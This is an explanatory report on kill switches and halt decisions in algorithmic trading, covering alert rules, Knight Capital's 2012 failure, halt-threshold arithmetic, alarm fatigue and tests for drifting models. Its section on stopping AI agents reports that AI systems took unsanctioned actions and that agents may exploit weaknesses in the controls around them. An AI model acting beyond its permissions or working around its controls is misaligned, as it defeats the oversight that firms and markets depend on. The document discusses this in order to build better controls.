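| 9 minutes 2 seconds | The last new order leaves the firm |
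| 9 minutes 40 seconds | The last venue confirms its cancellations |
| 14 minutes | Staff agree on the firm's true position |
| 22 minutes | Staff finish offsetting the position |

The alert meets the five-second maximum in Article 16. Finding somebody with authority took more than eight of the nine minutes before the halt. The 38 seconds it took to confirm the cancellations also need an explanation. Perhaps nine venues confirmed almost at once and staff had to log in separately to the tenth. The firm's exposure lasted until minute 22, so a target that covers only the first 9 minutes and 40 seconds omits more than half of that period.

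The organizer should compare the firm's list of open orders with each venue's own list, because the firm's switch will miss orders that aren't in its records. The organizer should also count the orders that the halt cancelled by mistake and record the largest unprotected position. Staff should practice with the ordinary controls too. At that morning's average pace, Citigroup sold about $340 million of shares in the three and a half minutes its trader needed to cancel the basket.

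A copy of the trading system may not have the same connections or passwords as the live one, so the real switch needs testing too. One safe way is to use it at the end of the day to cancel any remaining orders. Staff can also try each exchange's test system. Cboe's pages give different accounts of who can lift a futures block. One requires a call to the exchange's trade desk, while Cboe's *Risk Controls Summary* also lets the firm that pressed the switch reset it online. Staff should find out which applies before they need to lift a block.

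### Stopping an AI agent

Stopping an AI agent may not stop what it has already started. In an example from Gulf News, an agent sends a payment instruction to another system, and ending the agent does not necessarily cancel the payment. In trading, an agent might tell an execution algorithm at 10:00 to buy 500,000 shares over the day. If staff end the agent's process at 10:05, the algorithm can keep buying until the market closes. The agent may also have scheduled later tasks or passed work to a second agent.

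The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, after AI systems took unsanctioned or unintended actions in several incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC wants organizations to be able to "pull the plug" immediately. Ending the agent's process may not be enough, so organizations should also be able to restrict its network access quickly and cut its link to the infrastructure that runs the underlying AI model.

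The NCSC wrote this guidance for organizations in general, and a trading firm that cut the network first might lose the connection it needs to cancel orders. The firm should first block new orders at its gateway, then cancel the waiting ones, including the execution algorithm's remaining instructions. It can then disconnect the agent from the network and its model, and withdraw the agent's passwords and keys. The gateway and the cancellation system should run separately from the agent so that they keep working after it is disconnected.

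Separation also protects the switch from the agent. Turner reports the NCSC's warning that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them. The agency recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, with credentials that expire as soon as practical. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with British, Canadian and other cyber agencies, similarly recommends never granting agents broad or unrestricted access. An agent that can only propose orders to a gateway is much easier to stop than one that holds the passwords for ten exchanges. Few British financial firms currently let agents execute trades, so the others have time to build this separation first.

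### When the supplier controls the switch

Many firms rent trading algorithms that run on a supplier's computers. ESMA wants firms to be able to suspend these algorithms without the supplier's consent, but Duffus and May point out that older software contracts usually lack such a right. The person a firm names to make the decision may therefore have no real authority over the system.

A contractual right is of little use without a technical means of exercising it. If the supplier's orders pass through the firm's own gateway, the firm can block them there. If they go straight to the exchange, the firm needs a switch at the exchange. On Cboe's share and options exchanges, a firm that lets several technology providers trade under its identifier has a separate group of settings for each provider, so it must apply the block in every group. A firm that trades under another member's identifier,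 an arrangement called sponsored access, cannot change these settings. Only the sponsor can, so the firm needs a phone number at the sponsor that somebody always answers.

Suppliers can also withdraw a system that the firm wants to keep. At 5:21 pm New York time on Friday 12 June 2026, the American AI developer Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers to ensure compliance. Its other models remained available. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

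The order did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic could not separate American users from others, according to a British legal commentary on Mondaq. Anthropic understood the reason for the order to be a method of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. It disputed that reason, but this did not help customers whose software had stopped receiving answers. The order came after the New York stock market had closed for the weekend, so a firm that used either model in share trading had until Monday to adapt. An order at 11 am would have hit the firm during trading hours.

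Customers have little legal protection. Mondaq notes that Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that the law prohibits, without liability for the customer's losses. Running the model in a British data centre would not stop the supplier from shutting it off from abroad. The commentary recommends older models where they are good enough, since governments are less likely to restrict them. It also suggests planning how to switch to another supplier, conventional software or manual work.

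When a trading system's model stops running, the immediate danger is that conventional code keeps using the model's last answer. The currency dealer described earlier uses language models to turn news into signals of market mood. If the models stopped on a Friday evening, the dealer's prices on Monday could still be based on Friday's calm signals, despite a weekend of bad news. The dealer can give each signal an expiry time, say ten minutes, after which the pricing software ignores it and quotes more cautiously.

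The firm should also test and approve a fallback model in advance, because a change of provider may require new testing that nobody can do properly in the minutes after the main model is withdrawn. It should avoid a fallback that the same government order could remove. It can then cut off the main model without warning during a drill and check that the algorithm stops taking new risk but can still offset the positions it holds.

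## Deciding to halt within minutes

Staff with a working kill switch still have to decide whether to use it, often within minutes and based on little more than a few alerts and a position that looks wrong.

### Watching the trading as it happens

Article 16 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires a firm to monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time while it is sending orders to venues, including orders that clients send under the firm's trading code. Staff look for signs of disorderly trading. A firm that trades several products or markets must also monitor them together, because an algorithm that buys shares and sells futures can seem normal in each market even when the two positions no longer offset each other.

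Monitoring software must raise an alert within five seconds of the event behind it, a limit the UK has kept in its own version of the rules, *Resilience of Trading Systems*. The software must also raise an alert when an algorithm triggers a venue's circuit breaker, which pauses trading after a set price move. The five-second limit applies only to alerts. Article 16 requires firms to respond "as soon as possible", including by withdrawing from the market in an orderly way where necessary. A firm could therefore raise every alert on time and still trade for another half hour while its staff decided what to do.

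Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and the risk function must monitor its trading. The firm may assign the risk function's monitoring to a separate control unit or an outside company, as long as the people doing it do not report to the trader. ESMA adds that they should take no direct part in the trader's activity. It also says repeated soft blocks should alert the monitoring staff, so that someone else knows to check when a trader overrides 20 warnings in a minute.

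ESMA expects firms to write down what staff should do in situations such as an algorithm repeatedly hitting its hard blocks. Staff can then respond to an alert immediately with an action the firm chose in advance.

Regulators, venues and clearing firms sometimes see a problem before the trading firm does, so they must be able to reach its monitoring staff at any time. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* describes a clearing bank, which settles other firms' trades. The bank uses a machine-learning model to flag clients whose trading departs from its past pattern. The model cannot distinguish a new strategy from a malfunction, so the bank's risk managers ask the client which it is, but the client may not know in the first minutes of a failure.

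### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems, a router called SMARS, received parent orders from other parts of the firm and sent child orders to the exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how SMARS failed.

SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the parent order was complete. In 2012 the firm wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors' orders. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. On any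 server without the new code, the flag still started Power Peg.

| Time (New York) | What happened | The procedure that Knight lacked |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Knight moved the counter without retesting Power Peg | A rule to retest unused code after changing it |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician did not copy the new code to one of the eight servers | A second technician's check |
| 8:01 am, 1 August | Emails naming SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled" began, and 97 arrived before the market opened | A rule that made somebody read and act on them |
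| 9:30 am | The eighth server began to repeat customers' orders without end | A way to halt SMARS when its own output became abnormal |
| After 9:30 am | Technology staff searched for the cause while SMARS kept trading | Guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |
| During the search | Staff removed the new code from the seven sound servers | A response plan for serious incidents |
| About 10:15 am | SMARS stopped sending the orders | |

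At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in the "33 Account", where Knight temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to an order. The account had a limit of $2 million, which the faulty trading would have passed in under a second at that morning's average pace, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. The firm's main risk screen raised no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. It also did not display the limits, so anyone looking at it had to remember them.

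The account mixed positions from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where these had come from. Without knowing the source, Knight would have had to cut off several systems to halt safely, and the firm handled a tenth of the market. The unread emails named the router, which would have made the choice much easier. But Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody used them to diagnose the problem even after the market opened.

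When trouble began on the new software's first day, Knight's staff understandably removed it from the seven servers that had been working correctly. This restored the old code, so orders arriving there with the flag also started Power Peg. The staff had in effect made another untested change to a live system while it was losing money.

SMARS produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, although the rate probably rose after the failed repair.

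Soon afterwards Jamil Nazarali, a Citadel executive, said that a fault lasting more than half an hour meant a kill switch was either missing or had failed, according to Markets Media. The SEC's findings suggest that the missing instructions mattered at least as much as any missing switch. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown that stopped some strategies when losses passed a limit.

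Knight Capital had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks quoted prices from test data left over from a weekend drill and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that system without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. It paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges over the 2012 failure, in the agency's first case under Rule 15c3-5 (SEC, 2013).

### When to halt before knowing the cause

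Suppose an alert sounds and staff need t minutes to find out whether the fault is real. They can halt now, or keep trading until they know. If they halt and the system was sound, the firm pays C, the cost of a needless halt. If they wait and the fault is real, the firm loses L dollars a minute for t minutes. When the probability of a real fault is p, halting costs (1 − p) × C on average and waiting costs p × L × t. Halting is therefore cheaper when

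p > C / (C + L × t)

Doctors face the same problem when they must decide whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain. *The threshold model revisited* credits the original model to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives this probability as 1/(1 + benefit/harm). The formula for halting is the same, with L × t as the benefit of halting and C as the harm.

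A fault like Knight's loses $10 million a minute, so waiting five minutes for a diagnosis would lose $50 million. If a needless halt costs $2 million, staff should halt when the probability of a fault exceeds 2/(2 + 50), or 3.8%, even if they are fairly sure that nothing is wrong. If the fault would lose only $20,000 a minute, the same wait would lose $100,000 and the threshold would rise to 95%, so staff should keep trading unless they are almost certain of a fault.

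The formula assumes that the halt takes effect immediately, that losses grow steadily, and that staff reach the right answer after t minutes. It leaves out the cost of stopping a faulty system, because the firm will have to stop it either way. C should include possible losses on positions that the halt leaves unhedged.

The formula also counts only the firm's own average costs. A loss that could bankrupt the firm deserves more weight than its dollar amount, which lowers the threshold. Counting harm to others lowers it further. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%, which gave some other investors worse prices. At an SEC meeting two months later, a participant called the choice to stop processing orders a "commercial" decision for each firm. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, disagreed and said it also concerned confidence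 in the markets, as BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren't a "big red easy button"* (2012) reported.

### How likely an alert is to be right

Suppose a trading desk has a serious fault on one trading day in 500, and its alert goes off on 99% of days with a fault and 1% of days without one. Only about one in six alerts would be correct, although many people would guess that nearly all of them are.

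A bank with 100 such desks has about 50,000 desk-days in two years. Faults occur on 100 of them, and the alert catches 99. It also fires falsely on 499 of the other 49,900. Only 99 of the 598 alerts, or about 17%, are real, because days without a fault are so much more common than days with one.

If losses run at $10 million a minute, halting is still right, because the 17% chance that an alert is real is well above the 3.8% break-even point. Halting costs about $1.7 million per alert on average, and waiting costs about $8.3 million. The table shows how the decision changes with these figures.

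| Loss rate if the fault is real | Time to diagnose | Cost of a needless halt | Threshold | Best response to a 17% alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million a minute | 5 minutes | $2 million | 3.8% | Halt |
| $10 million a minute | 10 seconds | $2 million | 55% | Check first |
| $20,000 a minute | 5 minutes | $2 million | 95% | Keep trading and investigate |
| $20,000 a minute | 5 minutes | $10,000 | 9% | Halt |

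Even in a very fast failure, it is worth making a check that can settle whether to halt in ten seconds. One example is comparing the orders leaving a router with the orders that entered it. Knight had no such control, which would have shown that 212 incoming orders had produced millions of outgoing ones. The last row could describe a switch that stops a single algorithm instead of the whole desk. If a firm's halts are narrower and cost less, it can use them on weaker evidence, provided it stops the right algorithm.

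Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely during an incident, but for the fastest failures this hardly matters. With the figures in the first row, halting would remain cheaper until a needless halt cost about $10 million, five times the assumed amount. The estimates matter more for slower failures, but the firm also has more time to improve them. It can work out a threshold for each algorithm in advance, using order limits to estimate the fastest possible loss.

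The probability of a fault also rises when software has just changed. If new software causes a serious fault on one launch day in 20, the same alert on a launch day indicates a real fault about 84% of the time. Knight's failure came on the day its new code began to handle live orders, and Goldman's options error came a day after a launch that its monitoring staff knew nothing about. A list of the day's software changes beside the alerts would cost very little and could change how staff interpret them.

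A firm should also measure how often its alerts are false in live trading, since the rate may be higher than the designers intended. *RESCUE* (2026) measured false alarms from software that monitors AI-controlled robots and raises an alarm when they stop making progress. In one set of tests, the monitor caught 88% of failures, but intervening on every alarm would have done more good than harm only if the false-alarm rate was about 1% or less. The designers had chosen a setting meant to give 5%, and the actual rate was 7.25%.

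The break-even rate is higher for the trading desk in the first row. Halting on all 99 real alerts saves $4.95 billion, enough to pay for 2,475 needless halts, or one on about 5% of sound days. If the alert fired falsely more often than that, the firm would do better to investigate before halting. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, calls for evaluations to report the delay and false-positive rate of every trigger. A board could ask its executives for both figures.

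### Why people wait

If a risk officer halts a sound algorithm, the firm can calculate the lost income the same day, and everyone knows who ordered the halt. If the officer waits and the fault is real, most people will blame the software or whoever wrote it. The loss that a correct halt prevents never appears in the accounts. In the example, the officer is right to halt on every alert, but five out of six halts will stop a sound system, so colleagues may well conclude that the officer is prone to panic.

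Staff also tend to think they are close to a diagnosis. Someone finds a suspicious server and asks for two more minutes, and waiting two minutes always looks cheaper than halting. But even if the two-minute estimate is correct, the threshold for halting at $10 million a minute is only 9%, so a 17% alert still justifies a halt. If the lead comes to nothing, someone asks for another two minutes. Staff who compare each short delay with the cost of a halt can wait 45 minutes without ever deciding to wait that long.

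Unclear authority makes it harder to halt within minutes. Knight left the problem mainly to its technology staff, who had no instructions on when to disconnect a system. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Algorithmic Trading Briefing Note* (2015), written by staff of financial supervisors from ten countries and the EU, recommends that risk managers be able to delay or refuse activity they consider too risky until senior management has reviewed it. This is the right default, because trading stays stopped while executives find out what happened. The note also recommends that firms document and test their procedures for the worst cases.

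### What false alarms do to the people who hear them

Staff who have heard many false alarms may respond slowly to a real one. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers of alarm systems usually set the thresholds very low to avoid missing anything, so most alarms are false. In several experiments it cites, people who experienced frequent false alarms reacted more slowly or less often.

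Studies cited in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* report that devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient a day, more than 80% of which need no medical action. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses dealt effectively with only 39% of alarms. They silenced, ignored or switched off the others without finding the cause, or responded late. The share rose to 47% after the nurses received a manual on handling alarms, but this was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have contributed to the gain.

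The evidence from driving is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less likely to heed a collision warning, and others in which the rate of false alarms made little difference. In its second experiment, people ignored the warnings whether they were reliable or not. Many false alerts probably worsen a trading desk's responses, but a particular rate from a hospital ward can't be assumed to hold for traders, who deal with different alarms and have money at stake.

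Automation bias is the opposite error, in which people rely too much on a machine and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it leads people to overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. On a trading desk, staff might take the absence of alerts as proof that nothing is wrong. The report also describes a randomized experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistaken suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

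Experts seem less prone to automation bias than the participants in many experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the positive results came from paid online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake. Studies of experts doing the kind of work they do in their jobs found much weaker evidence of the bias or none.

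Experts sometimes abandon a correct judgment for an AI system's wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists did this in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, when estimating the share of tumor cells in tissue with AI help. These errors were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. The numbers are small, and the study reports them without a formal statistical test. Still, firms that use AI to sort alerts have reason for caution, because a risk officer with seconds to decide may accept a wrong verdict of "false alarm".

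### Letting the software decide

An automatic trigger halts trading when a measure such as position or loss passes a set level. It works even when staff would hesitate because they fear for their careers or are pursuing a promising lead on the cause. At Knight, a trigger tied to the 33 Account's $2 million limit could have stopped the orders almost as soon as they began.

*Agentic Trading* gives the example of a system that stops after losing 5% from its peak value. This trigger suits a strategy that is visibly losing money, but a runaway algorithm that keeps buying a share can push up the price and show a profit on paper until the firm tries to sell. A trigger based on position size, or on the ratio of orders to instructions, would catch it sooner.

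Trading firms have long worried about triggers that fire too easily. At the SEC's 2012 meeting, Anna Ewing of the exchange operator Nasdaq warned against treating a kill switch as a "big red easy button". Lou Steinberg, chief technology officer of the retail broker TD Ameritrade, wanted a "human discussion" before market makers or exchanges cut off his firm, because an automatic cutoff could unsettle the market they were trying to steady. Panelists still recommended using kill switches, according to *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, an account by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association.

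Steinberg's objection concerns C, which can be very high for a large broker because thousands of customers may be unable to sell during a halt. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) takes the opposite view and treats a halt to new positions as a low-cost default in trading. It contrasts this with fraud checks on payments, where an automatic refusal harms honest customers. A fund trading its own money may indeed lose little by missing a few hours of trades, but the paper's view is much harder to defend as a general rule for brokers and market makers.

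A conversation takes minutes, however, and at Knight each minute cost about $10 million. Steinberg's preference is reasonable when losses would build slowly or the system is essential to customers, but it makes little sense for a fast router whose output has no plausible innocent explanation. AI agents will probably make human discussion harder. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said in 2026 that relying on a person to oversee an agent's every action was unlikely to be realistic (Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*).

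A firm can use both automatic halts and human decisions on the same algorithm. Trading would halt automatically at an outer limit, set so far from normal trading that a sound system should almost never reach it. For smaller anomalies, a person would decide whether to halt. Nobody should be able to lift the automatic halt alone, as was possible under Goldman's arrangement.

### A time limit on the diagnosis

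The formula also gives the longest a diagnosis can take before halting becomes the better choice. If an alert has a 17% chance of being real, losses would run at $10 million a minute and a needless halt costs $2 million, the limit is about one minute. Staff who expect to need longer should halt immediately. At $20,000 a minute, the limit is more than eight hours, which is longer than the New York stock market's trading day. Staff can then investigate while trading continues, and the firm has the slower problem of deciding whether a strategy still works.

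People rarely know how long a problem will take to solve, so a fixed deadline is more practical than an estimate. An alert also becomes more likely to be real the longer it goes unexplained. Suppose staff can explain four in five false alerts within a minute, for example by finding a large client order or a frozen data feed. Of the 499 false alerts in the example, about 100 would remain unexplained, together with the 99 real ones. The probability of a fault would then have risen from 17% to about 50%, and waiting longer would make sense only if the answer would come within 12 seconds.

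The firm could build the deadline into the software. After a serious alert, a 60-second countdown would start, and the algorithm would halt at the end unless the risk officer on duty chose to continue and gave a reason. In the experiment on AI suggestions, people corrected fewer errors when doing so took effort. With this design, halting would take no effort. If the countdown started 20 times a day, though, officers could start choosing to continue out of habit, as people do when they dismiss pop-up warnings. The reasons officers gave would help show whether they had checked anything.

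Staff should also stop a system before they try to repair it. An exception might be a tested fix that takes seconds, such as switching to a backup data feed. But changing code on live servers can spread the fault if the diagnosis is wrong, as Knight's repair did. Staff can test a repair much more safely on a copy of the system that isn't connected to the market.

### Protecting the people who halt by mistake

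A deadline will not help much if the person who must meet it expects to lose a bonus for halting. In the example, each desk would have two or three false alerts a year, and halting on all of them would cost about $5 million. The same policy would avoid about $25 million a year in losses from real faults. The board could approve the $5 million in advance as an expected cost of the policy and charge it to the firm instead of the desk.

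The policy should guarantee that nobody will lose pay or promotion for a halt made in good faith, even if the alert was false. Reviewers should later judge the decision by what the officer could have known at the time. They should judge decisions to keep trading the same way, including those that turned out well. For example, an officer who ignored a 17% alert on a fast router and was lucky made a worse decision than one who halted a system that turned out to be sound.

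Some managers will object that this protection encourages careless halts, and traders could use a halt to escape a losing position or avoid blame for one. The firm can limit this by having the risk function review every halt for patterns, such as a desk that halts only when it is losing money. The firm should also share the lessons with other desks, as the Senior Supervisors Group recommends, so that they can correct the same weakness.

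None of the experiments on alarms or automation bias took place on a trading desk, so the case for protecting people who halt trading mistakenly rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. A firm can gather its own evidence by running the same surprise drill on several desks, some with this protection and some without, and comparing how long people take to halt trading.

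## Deciding whether a losing model is broken

A firm usually has weeks or months to decide whether to stop a model that may have drifted, but the losses alone are weak evidence of whether it has.

### Why a losing year proves little

Investors often rate a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average yearly return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility. Volatility here means the standard deviation of those yearly returns. A strategy with 10% volatility and a Sharpe ratio of 1 beats the risk-free rate by 10 percentage points a year on average. If its returns follow a bell curve, it still falls below that rate in about 16% of years, compared with 50% for a worthless strategy, which has a Sharpe ratio of 0. The examples below count any return under the risk-free rate as a loss.

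Suppose 10% of a firm's models of this kind are broken. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are broken, and 50 of those lose money this year. About 143 of the 900 sound models also lose money. A model that loses money this year therefore has a 50 in 193 (26%) chance of being broken. A second losing year in a row raises that chance to 52%, and a third to 78%.

The starting probability that a model is broken matters a great deal. Researchers try many ideas on past data and keep the ones that look best, some of which were just lucky. If half of a firm's new models never worked, a single losing year raises the probability that a given model is one of them from 50% to 76%. The same loss should worry a firm much more in a model's first year than in its tenth.

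Whether 26% is enough to stop a model depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a sound model earns $10 million a year on average and a broken one loses $4 million a year in trading costs. By the same reasoning as for an emergency halt, stopping pays on average once the probability of a broken model exceeds 10/(10 + 4), or 71%. The firm would keep trading after two losing years and stop after the third. Few clients would wait that long. The calculation also leaves out the risk that a broken model builds up a dangerous position.

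### How many years a test needs

A statistician would fix the acceptable error rates first and then work out how much data they require. Over T years, the measured Sharpe ratio differs from the true one by chance, with a standard error of about 1/√T. To condemn no more than 5% of sound models, the cut-off must lie 1.645 standard errors below S, the Sharpe ratio of a sound model. To catch 80% of worthless models, it must lie 0.842 standard errors above zero. Both conditions hold when S equals 2.49/√T, so

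T = (2.49 / S)²

For a Sharpe ratio of 1, this gives 6.2 years. The firm would then call the model broken if its measured Sharpe ratio was below 0.34.

| Sharpe ratio if sound | Sharpe ratio if broken | Returns needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 25 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25 years |
| 1 | 0 | 6.2 years |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 0 | 16 trading days |

Sharpe ratios near 10 are found in businesses such as market making, where a firm earns a little on each of a very large number of trades. The board of such a firm can learn a lot from a bad month. A fund with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would have to accept false alarms on 20% of sound models to cut the wait to 2.8 years, and it has almost no chance of noticing from returns alone that a model has lost half its value.

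### Testing as the results arrive

A firm can assess a model as results arrive, rather than wait for a fixed date, by using a test that the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s. The test updates a score with each new result and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The score is the logarithm of how much more probable the results would be from a broken model than from a sound one. If a sound model has a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a broken one has 0, each year adds 0.5 minus the ratio of the year's return to volatility. At 10% volatility, a gain of 3% adds 0.2 to the score and a loss of 10% adds 1.5.

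With the same error rates as before, the firm judges the model broken when the score reaches 2.77, the logarithm of 0.80/0.05, and sound when it falls to −1.56, the logarithm of 0.20/0.95. If the model is worthless, the score rises by 0.5 a year on average. It ends at 2.77 in 80% of cases and at −1.56 in the rest, so the average final score is about 1.9 and the test takes about 3.8 years on average (1.9/0.5). If the model is sound, the test takes about 2.7 years on average. In either case, it could take much longer.

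Wald's test assumes that the model was either sound or broken from the beginning. If a model works for five years and then fails, its old profits offset its new losses and delay the alarm. A related method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), prevents this by never letting the score fall below zero. If the alarm is set at a score of 2.6, a sound model with a Sharpe ratio of 1 triggers it about once in 20 years, and one that becomes worthless triggers it within about 3.4 years on average. A firm with 40 such sound models would still get about two false alarms a year.

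### Drawdowns and the assumptions behind them

Most managers watch a simpler measure, the drawdown, which is the fall in a strategy's value from its highest point so far. In *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017) calculated how deep and how long a sound strategy's current drawdown could be at the end of ten years. If the strategy has a Sharpe ratio of S, the drawdown has a 5% chance of being deeper than 1.5/S times annual volatility, and a 5% chance of having lasted longer than 2.14/S² years. For a Sharpe ratio of 1 and 10% volatility, those limits are a 15% fall and just over two years. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, a sound strategy has a 5% chance of being in a drawdown that has lasted seven years or more.

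A drawdown beyond the limit may come from bad luck, the manager's overestimate of the Sharpe ratio, or wrong assumptions behind the calculation. Rej and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot separate the first two, and suggest lowering the estimate until the drawdown is no longer extreme. For example, a fall of twice annual volatility would reduce an assumed Sharpe ratio of 1 to 0.75. All three researchers worked at Capital Fund Management, a Paris firm that runs such strategies for clients and benefits when clients are patient. But the mathematics does not depend on their motives, and Landolfi (2026) reproduced it with 20,000 simulated histories in *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion*.

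The limits apply to a date chosen in advance, but managers check every day. In Landolfi's simulations, the worst drawdown over five years for a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 was typically 1.37 times annual volatility, and one strategy in ten had a drawdown of at least 2.16 times. A manager who checks daily against a limit of 1.5 times annual volatility will therefore wrongly conclude that many sound strategies are broken.

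All these calculations assume that returns are normally distributed and that each day's return is independent of the last. Landolfi kept the Sharpe ratio at 1, changed the other features of the returns and recorded the drawdown that one strategy in ten would exceed over three years. This drawdown was 32% deeper than under the normal distribution for strategies that make small steady gains and occasionally lose heavily, such as selling insurance against market falls. For trend-following strategies, the depth hardly changed, but recovery took about 8% longer. Allowing for uncertainty about the true Sharpe ratio made the one-in-ten drawdown 23% deeper. Landolfi based the strategy types on published research and did not fit them to any real fund, so the percentages are only a guide.

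Persistent returns, which tend to continue in the same direction, cause a larger problem. If each day's return carried over 15% of the previous day's, the 6.2-year test would need about 8.4 years. With very persistent returns, Landolfi's one-in-ten drawdown was eight times as deep. Most of that increase came from the usual way of estimating annual volatility, which multiplies daily volatility by the square root of the number of trading days and is correct only if the days are independent. When Landolfi matched volatility over the full three years, persistent returns produced shallower drawdowns than independent ones. A manager who suspects persistence should therefore measure volatility over months as well as days before setting a limit.

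### August 2007, when the losses reversed

In August 2007, many hedge funds used computer models to choose some shares to own and others to sell short in equal amounts, so that general market movements would roughly cancel out. These funds lost heavily on Tuesday 7 August and Wednesday 8 August, although the market as a whole moved little, and most lost more on Thursday. On Friday the same share prices reversed and the funds recovered much of the loss. The press later reported losses for the month of 5% to 30% at some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds.

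Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, argue that the models had not suddenly stopped working. They think one large fund or bank desk had to sell its portfolio quickly, perhaps because lenders demanded cash after mortgage losses. Its sales pushed prices against every fund with similar holdings, and those funds reached their own loss limits and sold too, which pushed prices further. Many had cut their positions by Thursday, so they made their losses permanent and missed part of Friday's recovery.

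Suppose a fund trading at full size loses $5 million on Tuesday, $7 million on Wednesday and $8 million on Thursday. The table compares three decisions under two possible outcomes on Friday.

| Decision | Total loss if full-size positions gain $12 million on Friday | Total loss if they lose another $12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all positions | $8 million | $32 million |
| Halve them on Wednesday evening | $10 million | $22 million |
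| Close them on Thursday evening | $20 million | $20 million |

The manager who halved the positions early gave up only $2 million when the market recovered and saved $10 million when it did not. Closing everything on Thursday looks foolish only in hindsight, because nobody knew then what would happen on Friday. A fund with a lot of borrowed money might have had no choice, because lenders can force it to sell.

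Goldman Sachs's finance chief described moves of 25 standard deviations, several days in a row. Under a normal distribution, not even one such day would be expected in the lifetime of the universe, so the losses were overwhelming evidence against that distribution but much weaker evidence against the models. A manager could have learned more by simulating a simple strategy of the same kind. Khandani and Lo simulated one that buys the previous day's worst-performing shares and sells the best, and it lost money that week too. If a simple public strategy fails on the same days as a firm's secret one, other people's trading is a more likely cause than a fault in the firm's code.

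Their explanation, which they call tentative, rests on simulations and other indirect evidence because funds do not publish their positions. In a follow-up with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) simulated portfolios based on five common measures for choosing shares, such as the ratio of earnings to price. The results suggested that the selling began in July and continued until the end of the year. Records of individual trades suggested that market makers also withdrew money starting on 8 August, which left fewer buyers. The 2007 paper also found that the simple strategy had become less profitable over many years as competition grew, and that funds had to borrow more to maintain their returns. The managers who waited for Friday were right about that week, but their strategies may still have been becoming less profitable over the long term.

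Waiting was the wrong response at AXA Rosenberg, whose faulty risk model was already in use that August. The firm's poor returns resembled those of other quantitative funds, but its model was missing a conversion step, which a market recovery would not fix.

### Tyndaris v VWM

A dispute in the English High Court shows how a short run of losses can divide a manager and a client. In 2017 Tyndaris, a Monaco investment manager, agreed to run an account for VWM, the company of Hong Kong investor Samathur Li Kin-kan. An AI system called K1 would scan news and social media to gauge investor sentiment and predict the US stock market. Insurance Journal's *Going to Court Over Losses When Robot Is to Blame* (2019), which draws on court filings, reports that Li committed $2.5 billion, of which $250 million was his own cash and the rest was borrowed.

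Trading began in December. On the morning of 14 February 2018, K1 predicted that the S&P 500 share index would rise and ordered $1.5 billion of futures on it. American inflation figures came out higher than expected and the index fell. A stop-loss order sold the position at a loss of 1.4%, and the account lost $20.5 million. The index recovered within hours.

VWM demanded that Tyndaris suspend trading. Tyndaris then sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for about $22 million in losses, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do. They also disagreed about how thoroughly Tyndaris had tested K1 on past data.

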